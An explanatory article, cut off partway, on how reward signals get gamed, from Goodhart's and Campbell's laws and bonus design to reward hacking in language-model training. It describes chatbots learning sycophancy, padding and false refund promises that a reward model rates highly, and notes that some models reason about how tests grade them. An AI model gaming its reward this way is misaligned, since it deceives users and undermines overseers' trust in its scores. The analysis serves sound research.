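# Gaming of Learned and Adaptive Reward Signals

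## Reward signals and what it means to game them

A reward signal is any score, price, target or learned model that determines what reward a person or machine-learning system receives. Examples include sales commissions, the star ratings that rank sellers on a marketplace, and the numbers used to train a chatbot. Someone wants a result that is hard to measure, so they reward something easier to measure. Those subject to the signal may then game it by raising their reward without producing the result. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have studied this problem, largely under separate names such as the ratchet effect, Goodhart's law and reward hacking. While some reward rules stay fixed, others change in response to behaviour, and those subject to them can also exploit the way they change.

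### One support desk under three reward rules

A hypothetical software company wants its support desk to solve customers' problems at a reasonable cost, but it can't measure this directly. So after each conversation it sends the customer a one-question survey, from one star to five, and pays staff based on the answers. The *true objective* is what the company wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. The *proxy* is what the company measures and rewards instead, in this case the star rating. The *principal* is the party that sets the reward rule or runs the learning algorithm, in this case the company.

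At first the company pays a fixed bonus of $200 to any worker whose ratings average at least 4.5 over a quarter. Suppose a worker has 40 customers who would all answer the survey. She gets five stars from each of the 30 whose problems she solves and two stars from each of the other ten. Her average is 4.25, so she gets no bonus. She could earn it by solving four more problems, or by marking five of the failed conversations as duplicates, which stops the survey from going out. Marking the duplicates would raise her average to 4.57 over the remaining 35 customers, but all ten problems would still be unsolved.

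The company later replaces the fixed threshold with a moving target. Everyone's target starts at 4.5, and after that each worker's target is her previous average plus 0.1. This is an *adaptive rule*, meaning that its future terms depend on observed behaviour. A worker who can honestly reach 4.8 and does so immediately gets one bonus. Her target then rises to 4.9, so she gets no more bonuses if she stays at 4.8. A colleague of the same ability who lets his average sit at 4.5, then 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, gets four. He hasn't faked any surveys, but he has given worse service than he could for three quarters because better service would have cost him money later. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

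Finally the company brings in a chatbot. Training one means trying out enormous numbers of replies, far more than customers could ever rate, so the company takes its old conversations with their star ratings and trains a second model to predict the rating from the text. That second model is a *reward model*: a model trained on human or AI judgements to score answers, and then used as the reward in training. The chatbot is the *policy*, the rule that turns situations into actions or answers; here it turns a customer's message into a reply. Training shifts the policy towards replies that the reward model scores highly. But customers mostly fill in the survey straight after the conversation, before they know whether the fix has held, and so the old five-star conversations include plenty that were warm, confident and wrong. A chatbot can learn the warmth and the confidence without the competence.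 In their survey of the field, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list needless length, agreement with the user and an authoritative tone among the features that real systems pick up in this way. (The usual reward model learns from people's choices between two answers rather than from stars. The weakness is the same.)

A learned reward signal is not necessarily adaptive. If a company freezes its reward model for a whole training run, the model is a fixed rule, although nobody wrote it down. It becomes adaptive once the company collects ratings of its chatbot's new replies and retrains the reward model on them.

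### The loop, and where gaming enters

The fixed bonus, the moving target and the chatbot all run through the same five steps.

1. **The principal announces the rule, or the subject infers it.** The company can pin the 4.5 threshold to the wall. A chatbot in training gets no notice, but the training run tries many replies and receives a score for each, which amounts to mapping the rule by trial and error. Staff can start gaming already at this point, by bargaining for an easy threshold or by probing which conversations trigger a survey.
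2. **The subject responds.** Behaviour moves towards whatever the proxy picks up: easy customers before hard ones, refunds before repairs, pleasant replies before correct ones.
3. **The principal records the response.** The record can change while behaviour stays as it was, as with the five vanished conversations. The psychologist Donald Campbell, who worked on how governments evaluate their own programmes, had a police example. As Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, told it, reported petty thefts in Chicago jumped when a new police chief reformed the bookkeeping. Had the chief left the records alone, Campbell thought, resentful patrolmen would have produced a crime wave for him by starting to write down the complaints they had been leaving out. The people who supply ratings can game as well. In a paper from 1971 that reached print two decades later, Campbell (1991), in *Methods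 for the Experimenting Society*, expected residents to exaggerate their complaints once they believed that survey answers steered public money, and he saw no easy way to control it.
4. **The principal updates the rule.** Under the fixed bonus nothing happens here. Under an adaptive rule the record from the previous step is the raw material for the next terms, so behaviour pays twice, once through today's reward and once through tomorrow's rule. The worker who holds his average at 4.5 is giving up nothing today and buying an easier target.
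5. **The subject responds again,** now to the new terms and with some idea of how the terms move. The principal may read the new record as fresh evidence about service, although it consists partly of reactions to the principal's own earlier rule. In AI training, Wang and colleagues argue, such rounds of mutual adjustment often stabilise the evaluator's blind spots instead of removing them.

### What counts as gaming

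*Gaming* means raising one's reward in a way that does not serve the true objective as the reward assumes. For example, a bonus for high customer ratings assumes that workers raise their average by solving problems better. A worker who hides failed conversations to raise her average is gaming the bonus because she breaks that assumption, even though her customers are no worse off than before.

Some definitions are narrower. According to Wang and colleagues, Skalse and colleagues use "reward hacking" only for cases where optimising an imperfect proxy lowers expected performance on the true objective, which would exclude the hidden conversations. Wang and colleagues also include cases where a model merely bypasses the intended objective. They define a "proxy gap" as the true value of an output minus its proxy score. A large gap can be harmless. If every customer gave exactly one star too few,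 for example, the best worker would still rank first. The damage starts when the proxy ranks worse work above better work, because a subject can then gain by switching to the worse.

*Honest improvement* raises the reward through the channel that the principal was counting on, as when a worker learns the product and solves more problems. A rough test is whether the principal would still be glad to pay after seeing how the score came about. This test gives no clear answer when people disagree about the true objective. Campbell described such a dispute in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). In Texarkana, private contractors taught struggling pupils for pay that depended on the pupils' gains in an achievement test, and the contractors were found to be teaching the answers to items on the final test. They replied that the agreed goal was to improve scores on that test. Most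 people found this scandalous, but Campbell noted that people still debated whether a contractor might drill pupils on similar items from other tests.

An *outside attack* comes from someone whose reward is not set by the signal. A competitor who floods the survey with one-star ratings is attacking the desk. A worker who gets her friends to post five-star ratings uses much the same technique, but she is gaming the survey because it sets her reward.

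In an *accident*, the score moves although nobody adjusted anything to move it. A bug in the survey software might drop low ratings, or the score might move by chance. Campbell's 1969 paper describes a case of chance that is hard to tell from gaming. After a record 324 traffic deaths in 1955, Connecticut cracked down on speeding. Deaths fell to 284 the next year, and the governor announced that the programme had saved 40 lives. Campbell accepted that the crackdown had some effect, but an exceptionally bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one whatever anybody does, so at least part of the drop was an artefact. He then drily advised administrators who need a success, earned or not, to start the programme in the very worst year and the very worst place. An administrator who followed this advice would be gaming the score, which the governor was not, but their figures would look the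 same.

### Gaming without intention

The definition does not require a plan to cheat, and even people drift into gaming without one. Business of Government (2019) warned that employees who see managers track progress by customer survey scores will probably come to think that maximising the scores is the strategy. They may believe that they are doing the job well.

With an AI system the point goes further, because training can produce gaming through arithmetic alone. Suppose that a customer disputes a charge and the chatbot has two possible replies. One explains, correctly, that the company cannot refund it. The other promises, falsely, that a refund is on its way. At the start the chatbot makes the false promise 5% of the time. The reward model, trained on ratings from customers who had not yet checked their bank accounts, scores the false promise at 4.5 and the accurate reply at 4.0. Under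 a simple textbook update, each round of training multiplies the odds of the false promise by *e* raised to the difference in score:

new odds = old odds × e^(4.5 − 4.0) ≈ old odds × 1.65

The odds of the false promise start at 1 to 19. After six rounds they are about even, and after twelve the chatbot makes the false promise more than 95% of the time. The calculation uses only how often each reply occurs and what it scores, so it doesn't depend on whether a reply is true or on any wish to deceive. Practical training methods are more complicated and usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. This penalty limits the shift but does not reverse it.

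Early in training, a rising score often goes with better answers. According to Wang and colleagues, the score becomes less reliable as strong optimisation pushes the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features come to dominate the score.

This also separates accidents from gaming in a trained system. If the chatbot makes a false promise once, that is an error, but it becomes gaming if training makes the promise more frequent because it scored well. This holds regardless of what happens inside the model, so gaming does not require intention. Intention may still be present in some cases, since some recent models reason explicitly about how a test will grade them, and it matters a good deal for predicting what such a model will do next.

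### Goodhart, Campbell and a much-quoted sentence

Campbell was arguably the first to describe how indicators get gamed. In 1969 he warned that relying on social indicators would tend to "make the indicators themselves the goal of social action", in place of the underlying problems. His 1971 paper added that the validity of indicators was likely to change once decisions depended on them. The version now known as Campbell's law is in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, which he published in December 1976 after presenting a version in Hungary in May 1974. It states that the more decision-makers use a quantitative indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more likely it is to distort the processes it is meant to monitor. Campbell took his evidence seriously but called it predominantly anecdotal.

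In the memoir *Whither Now?*, Charles Goodhart (1997) recalled that his research at the Bank of England had found a stable relationship between how much money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used the finding as one argument for lifting its direct controls on lending in 1971. Broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, then grew far faster than the relationship implied, and his equation broke down within a couple of years of his estimating it. Critics blamed lax monetary policy, but Goodhart attributed much of this to the banks, which the new regime had encouraged to compete for deposits by offering better interest rates. He also noticed that similar equations were failing in most developed countries, and that the worst failure was almost always in the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

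Goodhart turned this into what he called a "jocular footnote" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975, reprinted 1984), a paper for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original version, which is that any regularity observed in statistics "will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it in order to control something. Goodhart's version doesn't mention cheating or targets. The banks in his example were competing for business under new rules, and the regularity still collapsed.

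The economist Robert Lucas made the general argument in 1976. A relationship in past data reflects the choices people made under the old policy. When the policy changes, their choices change, so the old relationship is a poor guide to the new policy's effects. Goodhart pointed to this "Lucas critique" as the serious point behind his joke.

The sentence that most people quote as Goodhart's law came two decades later. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, applied the name to the claim that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern cited Hoskin in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which is about the auditing of British universities, and wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is the most memorable and the most absolute. Goodhart's regularity only *tends* to collapse, and Campbell's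 corruption grows as more decisions depend on the indicator, so both allow for a proxy that is still useful even though people game it somewhat.

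## Why a measure that predicts well fails once it is rewarded

Principals usually choose a proxy because it has predicted the true objective well. For example, a company might reward high star ratings because, in past conversations, customers who gave five stars mostly had working software. Once the proxy is rewarded, this relationship can weaken for several reasons, some of which don't require anyone to be dishonest or even to know how rewards are determined.

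### Four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of failure, which often occur together.

*Regressional failure* comes from ordinary error in the measure. If a score is true quality plus luck, the highest scorers will be better than average but also luckier than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses Goodhart's law as a problem for giving AI systems the right goals, gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Suppose that quality and luck vary equally and both follow a bell curve. A candidate who scores four points above average then has an expected quality only two points above average. The principal can allow for this by expecting less of the top scorer, who is still the best bet.

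*Extremal failure* happens when selection reaches a range in which nobody has checked the relationship between the measure and its target. A wind gauge's readings can track damage closely in ordinary weather but badly in a hurricane, because the gauge may read too low in winds above its design range. This failure is harder to anticipate than regressional failure because data from ordinary weather don't show it.

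*Causal failure* happens when the principal acts on something that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, but making an answer longer does not make it more informative.

*Adversarial failure* requires a second party with goals of its own. In the standard story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

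Only adversarial failure requires someone who responds to the rule. Selection alone produces regressional and extremal failure, and in causal failure the principal's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A company can therefore end up with a poor measure even if none of its staff have gamed it. The distinction is less clear in AI training, where the training procedure searches for high-scoring outputs much as an employer picks high-scoring candidates, so extremal or causal failure can become reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* leaves out adversarial failure because the models it tested were too weak for it, and cautions against extrapolating its results to models that are strong enough.

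### Three outputs, worked in full

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small numerical example of extremal failure. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives a good one 49% of the time, a fair one 49% of the time and a rare one 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature on which the rare answer gets the maximum score, so the proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Over the model's original answers, the proxy and true quality have a correlation of 0.88, so the proxy would look accurate if tested on a sample of them.

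Training then multiplies each answer's probability by e^(b × proxy), where b represents optimisation pressure, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The refund example in the previous section uses this update, with b equal to the number of rounds. The same formula also gives the exact solution when a developer maximises the mean proxy score minus a penalty of 1/b times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far a trained policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy.

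| b | Good answer | Fair answer | Rare answer | Mean proxy | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 10 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 30 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 100 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 160 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.630 | 0.650 |
| 300 | 6% | 0% | 94% | 0.639 | 0.429 |
| limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The good answer quickly displaces the fair one because their proxy scores differ by 0.14. The rare answer gains on the good one far more slowly because their scores differ by only 0.02. Once the fair answer has almost gone, further pressure can only move probability from the good answer to the rare one. Past b ≈ 121, the model is worse than it was before training. The good and rare answers become equally likely at b ≈ 160, when e^(0.02b) equals the initial ratio of their probabilities, 0.49/0.02.

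In general, as b increases, mean quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and proxy score over the model's *current* outputs. This covariance is positive when outputs with above-average proxy scores also tend to have above-average quality. In the table, it starts out positive because most of the variation is between good and fair answers, which the proxy ranks correctly. It turns negative near b = 29, even though the proxy hasn't changed, because most of the remaining variation is then between good and rare answers, which the proxy ranks wrongly.

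Between b = 30 and the limit, true quality falls by more than half while the mean proxy score rises only from 0.619 to 0.640, so a dashboard tracking the proxy would show little of the decline.

The initial improvement is not guaranteed either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports exact calculations with five outputs and two proxies, starting from a mean true reward of 0.3085. One proxy favours outputs that are bad but initially rare. Reweighting the outputs under this proxy raises the true reward to about 0.67 before it falls to about 0.40. Drawing many outputs and keeping the highest-scoring one raises it to about 0.68 before it eventually falls towards 0.10. Under the other proxy, both methods lower the true reward from the start.

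### The best bonus rate for a flawed measure

Economists reached a similar conclusion from the employer's side. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several tasks in 1991. The simple version here follows George Baker.

A worker divides her effort between two tasks, written a = (a₁, a₂). The value to the company is f·a, meaning f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, and measured performance is g·a. Effort costs her |a|²/2, where |a|² is a₁² + a₂², so each extra unit of effort on a task costs more than the last. The company can't see value directly, so it pays a salary plus a bonus of β for each unit of measured performance.

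1. The worker chooses a to maximise β(g·a) − |a|²/2. One more unit of effort on task 1 earns her βg₁ and costs her a₁, so she stops at a₁ = βg₁. The same goes for task 2, which gives a = βg. Her effort follows the measure, and f plays no part in it.
2. The company can adjust the salary until the job is just worth taking, so it gains most by maximising value minus effort cost. With a = βg, this is β(f·g) − β²|g|²/2.
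3. The slope of this expression is f·g − β|g|², which is zero at **β = f·g / |g|²**.

Suppose solving problems is worth 1 per unit of effort and charming customers is worth nothing, so f = (1, 0). If both raise ratings equally, g = (1, 1) and the best rate is 1/2. The net gain is 0.25, half of the 0.5 the company could get by paying for solved problems directly. At a rate of 1, the worker puts one unit of effort into each task, which produces a value of 1 at a cost of 1, so the net gain is zero. If charm raises ratings three times as much as solving problems does, g = (1, 3). The best rate falls to 0.1 and the net gain to 0.05, while a rate of 1 produces a loss of 4. Any rate above twice the best one is worse than no bonus at all.

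Part of that fall in the rate reflects only the choice of units, since doubling every rating would halve the best rate and change nothing else. To isolate alignment, let f and g have the same length and let θ be the angle between them. The best rate is then cos θ, and the company gets a fraction cos²θ of the gain that a perfect measure would allow. At 60 degrees, the company should pay half the full rate, and it gets a quarter of the possible gain. At 90 degrees, it should pay no bonus. Incentives should be weak when the measure is poorly aligned because useful effort grows in proportion to the bonus rate, while the cost of all effort grows with the square of the rate.

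Holmström and Milgrom added that workers divide their attention among tasks, so a bonus on an easily measured task can draw effort away from an important one that nobody can measure. A flat salary may then be best, even if the measured task is measured perfectly. The formula is also hard to apply because it requires the angle between value and measure, which a company that cannot measure value will struggle to estimate. It also describes only a single worker. If workers differ in how easily they can game the measure, it also becomes less informative about which of them are good.

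### How rarely two rewards are "unhackable"

The three-output example goes wrong because the proxy ranks the rare answer above the good one. A proxy that never ranked anything the wrong way round would avoid this, even if it missed some distinctions. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when this is possible in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two reward functions *hackable* if some available change of policy raises the expected total of one and lowers that of the other, and *unhackable* otherwise.

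The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If she rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the rewards are unhackable, because whenever one set of rooms earns more than another, it is worth at least as much to her. If she rewards only the attic, the rewards are hackable, because the attic alone earns more than the other two rooms together, even though those are worth more to her.

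The safe version is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose instead that it can clean each room with any probability. A robot that cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else earns a proxy reward of 0.6 and is worth 0.6. One that cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0.5 but is worth 1.5. The proxy therefore ranks the first robot higher, even though the second is worth more.

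Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the normal situation. If policies may randomise freely, two rewards are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or when one is constant and therefore useless as a guide. The same result holds among policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, and among those that are almost deterministic. Expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so small changes in probability can raise the proxy reward slightly while lowering the true reward. But for any finite set of policies that differ in these frequencies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

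The theorem covers environments with finitely many situations and actions. More importantly, it proves that a wrongly ranked pair exists but not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict. It counts policies that would serve the owner very well but score badly on the proxy, even though training on the proxy is unlikely to produce them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. By this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable if fully optimising it yields less true reward than the reference policy does. The three-output proxy is also hackable in this sense, since fully optimising it yields a true reward of 0.4, compared with 0.743 for the reference policy.

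### Where proxy and true reward part

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) explains the turning point geometrically. It describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces, and a reward is a direction in the same space. Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, both rewards rise at first.

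Eventually the policy reaches a face of the shape. From there it can raise the proxy only by moving along the face, which may lower the true reward. Similarly, a support worker with idle hours can solve more problems and also be more charming, but once her hours are full, spending more time on charm means solving fewer problems.

Along the steepest path, the proxy gained per unit of movement falls with each new face. Once it drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's vector, further movement would reduce some true reward within an angle θ of the proxy. A principal who knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ can avoid this by stopping at that point. In simulations, this stopping rule prevented every drop in true reward, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule is deliberately pessimistic because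 it guards against every true reward that the principal considers possible. If she underestimates the angle, the guarantee no longer holds.

A small error in the reward can have a large effect. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent that reaches the real goal receives a large reward M but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy also gives a reward of M/20 for being in an intermediate state on the way to the goal. An agent that maximises its average reward under the proxy will stay in that intermediate state forever.

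### Rare but enormous errors

How often extreme errors occur can matter more than the average size of the error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a measure as the goal plus an independent error and look only at the top scorers. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, the correlation between measure and goal shrinks extremely slowly towards zero as selection gets stricter. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, so that huge errors are more common than huge successes, the correlation among top scorers becomes negative and stricter selection does harm. Their rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors is that a measure with a correlation of 0.9 should not be used to select more narrowly than about the top half, and that safely picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

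*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this to language models, whose developers commonly use a KL penalty to limit the damage from a flawed reward model. Error is *heavy-tailed* in the paper's sense if the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential. Shifting the policy so that it produces answers scoring above a high threshold t with probability c/t adds roughly c to the mean score, however high t is. If the error is heavy-tailed, the original policy already produces such answers often enough that the KL divergence needed for the shift approaches zero as t rises. The policy can therefore reach an arbitrarily high mean score with very little KL divergence, and its true quality may be no better than at the start.

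If error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit. But Kwa and colleagues concede that independence probably fails in practice. The heavy-tail theorem establishes only that catastrophic policies exist. When the penalty is a fixed multiple of the KL divergence, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and divergence would both grow without limit, in which case true quality could rise. They still expect catastrophic results in many cases where developers rely on KL limits naively, for example by capping the divergence or by adjusting the penalty to hold it near a target. When they examined two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, the scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random text. This suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are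 light-tailed, and it is weak evidence about future reward models.

### Very large outcome spaces

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the true objective a proxy must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it. Their agent knows its environment and pursues a reward that depends only on outcomes. The bound is

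information needed ≥ (1 / p) × D

Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D grows with the number of bits needed to specify a safe outcome. The factor 1/p appears because a safe outcome may be unattainable, so the proxy must also rank many alternatives correctly.

The bound depends heavily on its inputs. Suppose that safety requires an expected true reward of 0.5, that maximising an arbitrary reward would yield about 0.01, and that p is one in a million. D is then about 2.3 bits and the bound about 2.3 million bits, which is less data than an ordinary photograph contains. Marklund and colleagues have far larger numbers in mind. For a coding agent, an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs, which they suggest might take terabytes to specify. The list of alternatives might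 run to millions or billions, so the bound would be more information than any designer could supply.

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the reward of one gives no information about another. But reward models are useful because they generalise from one case to similar ones. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which rewards are the same within clusters of similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement is still prohibitive. This argument holds only if similar outcomes are about equally attainable, and it still treats rewards in different clusters as independent. The proof also assumes that the proxy is fixed before the agent learns about its environment, so it doesn't cover a principal who keeps correcting the proxy. Such a principal has an adaptive rule, which can be gamed in other ways.

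### Proxies that hold up

These results don't show that every rewarded measure must fail. Gans proves that if the reward equals true quality, reweighting by it never lowers mean quality, however strong the pressure. The covariance rule extends this result to any proxy that always rises with quality, even if its scale is badly distorted.

Even a flawed proxy can often be optimised without lowering the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues ran their simulations over a wide range of small environments with randomly generated rewards, and the true reward dropped in only 19.3% of cases. In the rest, the fully optimised policy was as good as any reached during optimisation. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built flawed proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. The researchers chose the environments and the flaws, so neither figure is an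 estimate of how often real proxies fail, but both show that failure is not automatic.

Proxies also remain reliable when differences in the true goal are larger than the proxy's possible error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a "benign" regime in which the goal has a heavier tail than the error, so the highest scores mostly reflect real success. If one software fix would cut a company's crashes from thousands a day to ten, even an inaccurate crash counter would be enough to identify it.

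Limited pressure also helps. In the three-output example, every setting up to b ≈ 121 beats the untrained model. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can improve on an uninformed policy if the agent optimises it weakly enough. They call this Goldilocks' law. But the developer can't use the proxy's past record to decide when to stop. Before training, the three-output proxy has a correlation of 0.88 with quality. At b = 100, the correlation over the model's current answers is almost exactly −1, and the developer can discover this only by checking the true quality of new answers.

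## Gaming a rule that is known in advance

A principal who can predict how people will respond to a reward rule can choose the rule with that response in mind. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between Jury, the principal, and Contestant, the person she judges. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people on their measured features. Contestant reads the rule and changes his features if he would gain more from acceptance than he would lose by changing them. Jury succeeds if she reaches the correct verdict for his *original* features. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other then responds.

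The paper's example is school admissions. The number of books in a pupil's home correlates with success at school, but once parents know that the school uses it to select pupils, they can buy books that nobody reads. Suppose the school wants pupils whose homes already had at least 100 books, and a place is worth the price of 50 books to every family. If the school sets the bar at 100, every family with 51 or more buys enough books to reach it. If the school sets the bar at 149, a family with 100 books buys another 49 and gets in, while a family with 99 would need 50 and doesn't buy them. The school then admits exactly the pupils it wanted, but some families who deserved a place have to spend nearly its full value on unread books.

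The school can be this exact only because it knows every family's *manipulation cost*, which is how difficult or expensive it is for them to move a measured behaviour away from its natural level.

### How far people move

Many rules pay people different amounts instead of accepting or rejecting them. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) studies a linear rule that pays α + β·x, where x lists a person's measured behaviours, β gives the weight on each, and α is a fixed amount.

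Let x be her natural behaviour and z the behaviour she chooses once the rule is in force. The change costs her ½(z − x)′C(z − x), where the matrix C holds her manipulation costs. If each behaviour has its own cost, this becomes ½c₁(z₁ − x₁)² + ½c₂(z₂ − x₂)² + …. Because the terms are squared, each further step away from her natural level costs more than the last.

1. She chooses z to maximise α + β·z minus the cost of the change.
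2. One more unit of the first behaviour earns her β₁ and costs her c₁(z₁ − x₁). She stops where the two are equal, at z₁ = x₁ + β₁/c₁.
3. The same reasoning for all behaviours together gives her best response, **x\* = x + C⁻¹β**.

Suppose a lender sets credit limits from texting, which is easy to change, and calling, which is hard to change. In past data, a customer's ideal limit is exactly 3 times her texting plus 2 times her calling, each measured relative to the average customer. The difficulty of manipulation is 1 for texting and 10 for calling. If the lender uses 3 and 2 as weights, every customer raises her texting by 3/1 = 3 and her calling by 2/10 = 0.2. This raises her limit by 3 × 3 + 2 × 0.2 = 9.4 and takes 4.7 units of effort.

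This need not hurt the lender's predictions, because everyone's limit has risen by the same 9.4 and the customers haven't hidden anything. The lender can subtract 9.4 from α to correct every limit, which means the customers have wasted their effort.

Predictions become less accurate when some people can game the rule more easily than others. Suppose half the customers can't change their behaviour at all and the other half face only half the costs above. The second group's limits rise by 18.8 and the first group's don't change. If the lender subtracts the average rise of 9.4 from every limit, the second group's limits are still 9.4 too high and the first group's are now 9.4 too low. The lender can't correct this because it can't tell whether a high score comes from a good customer or from someone who is good at gaming.

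### Weights that allow for the response

Ordinary regression chooses the weights that would have made the smallest squared errors in past data. A *strategy-robust* rule minimises the errors that will remain after people respond. If y is the right decision for each person, its weights minimise the average of

(y − α − β·(x + C⁻¹β))²

The weights β appear twice because they both score behaviour and change it.

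LASSO, a popular variant of regression, also shrinks weights, but it does so to remove weak predictors and make the rule less sensitive to chance patterns in the data. Its penalty on large weights does not depend on how hard each behaviour is to fake. In the lender's case, LASSO takes the same amount off both weights, so calling, which has the smaller weight, drops out first even though it is harder to fake.

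The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) of several rules the lender could use. It assumes that texting and calling are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the lender adjusts α for any average shift.

| Rule | Weight on texting | Weight on calling | Error if nobody games | Error if half the customers game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 3 | 2 | 0 | 9.4 |
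| LASSO, mild penalty | 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| LASSO, strong penalty | 1 | 0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Strategy-robust | 0.92 | 1.63 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Same limit for everyone | 0 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Regression fits the past data perfectly, but once customers respond to the rule, it does far worse than ignoring the data. A strong LASSO penalty reduces the error, but no LASSO penalty gets it below about 2.9. The robust rule cuts the weight on texting by more than two thirds and the weight on calling by less than a fifth. It keeps some weight on texting because even a behaviour that people fake carries some information, and dropping it would push the error back above 3.

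The lender also has to stick to the rule. Under the robust weights customers fake only a little texting, so texting looks more reliable, and rerunning an ordinary regression on the new data would raise its weight from 0.92 to 1.48. The error would appear to fall slightly, to 2.3, but would rise to 2.9 once customers had responded to the new weights. Frankel and Kartik, in *Improving Information*, draw the same contrast between the best committed rule and the best reaction to the data, which gives the data more weight. They suggest that a search engine or a government programme may be able to commit, but that competing lenders may not, since a market settles on whatever allocation looks best after the fact.

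### The Kenya experiment

Björkegren and colleagues tested robust rules in Kenya on people with real money at stake. About 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital loan at the time. Digital lenders score applicants on how they use their phones, and some applicants have learned to exploit this. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a swindler had used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for months, then taken $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

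*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes an experiment with 1,557 participants. Each installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, from calls and texts to battery level. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid weekly rewards instead.

The first phase measured manipulation costs by comparing participants' behaviour at different prices. In some weeks participants got a flat payment, which showed their natural behaviour. In other weeks the app offered each of them a randomly chosen price for a randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, up to a limit. By the best-response formula, the estimates imply that paying one cent per action leads a person to send about 29 extra texts a week, but to make only two extra calls and receive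 about one. Responses grew roughly in proportion to the price, as quadratic costs imply, although people reacted less to deductions than to rewards. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change behaviour as someone at the 10th.

In the second phase the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, depending on a trait it predicted from their behaviour. When the trait was income, for example, a higher predicted income meant a higher payment. The researchers randomly varied the target trait, whether a standard LASSO rule or a robust rule set the payment, and whether participants could see the rule. Those who could see it got the weights in rounded form, such as 5 shillings for every 10 calls made, and a calculator for trying out different behaviour.

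For income, the standard rule added 0.625 cents for each call made and 0.065 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The robust rule reduced the reward for calls slightly, to 0.542 cents, and the deduction for sending texts much more, to 0.107 cents. It also replaced the reward for texts received with a deduction for evening texts, which are harder to change.

The researchers then compared what they had paid each person with what her actual trait warranted. Over all traits together, the typical errors were:

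| | Secret rule | Disclosed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

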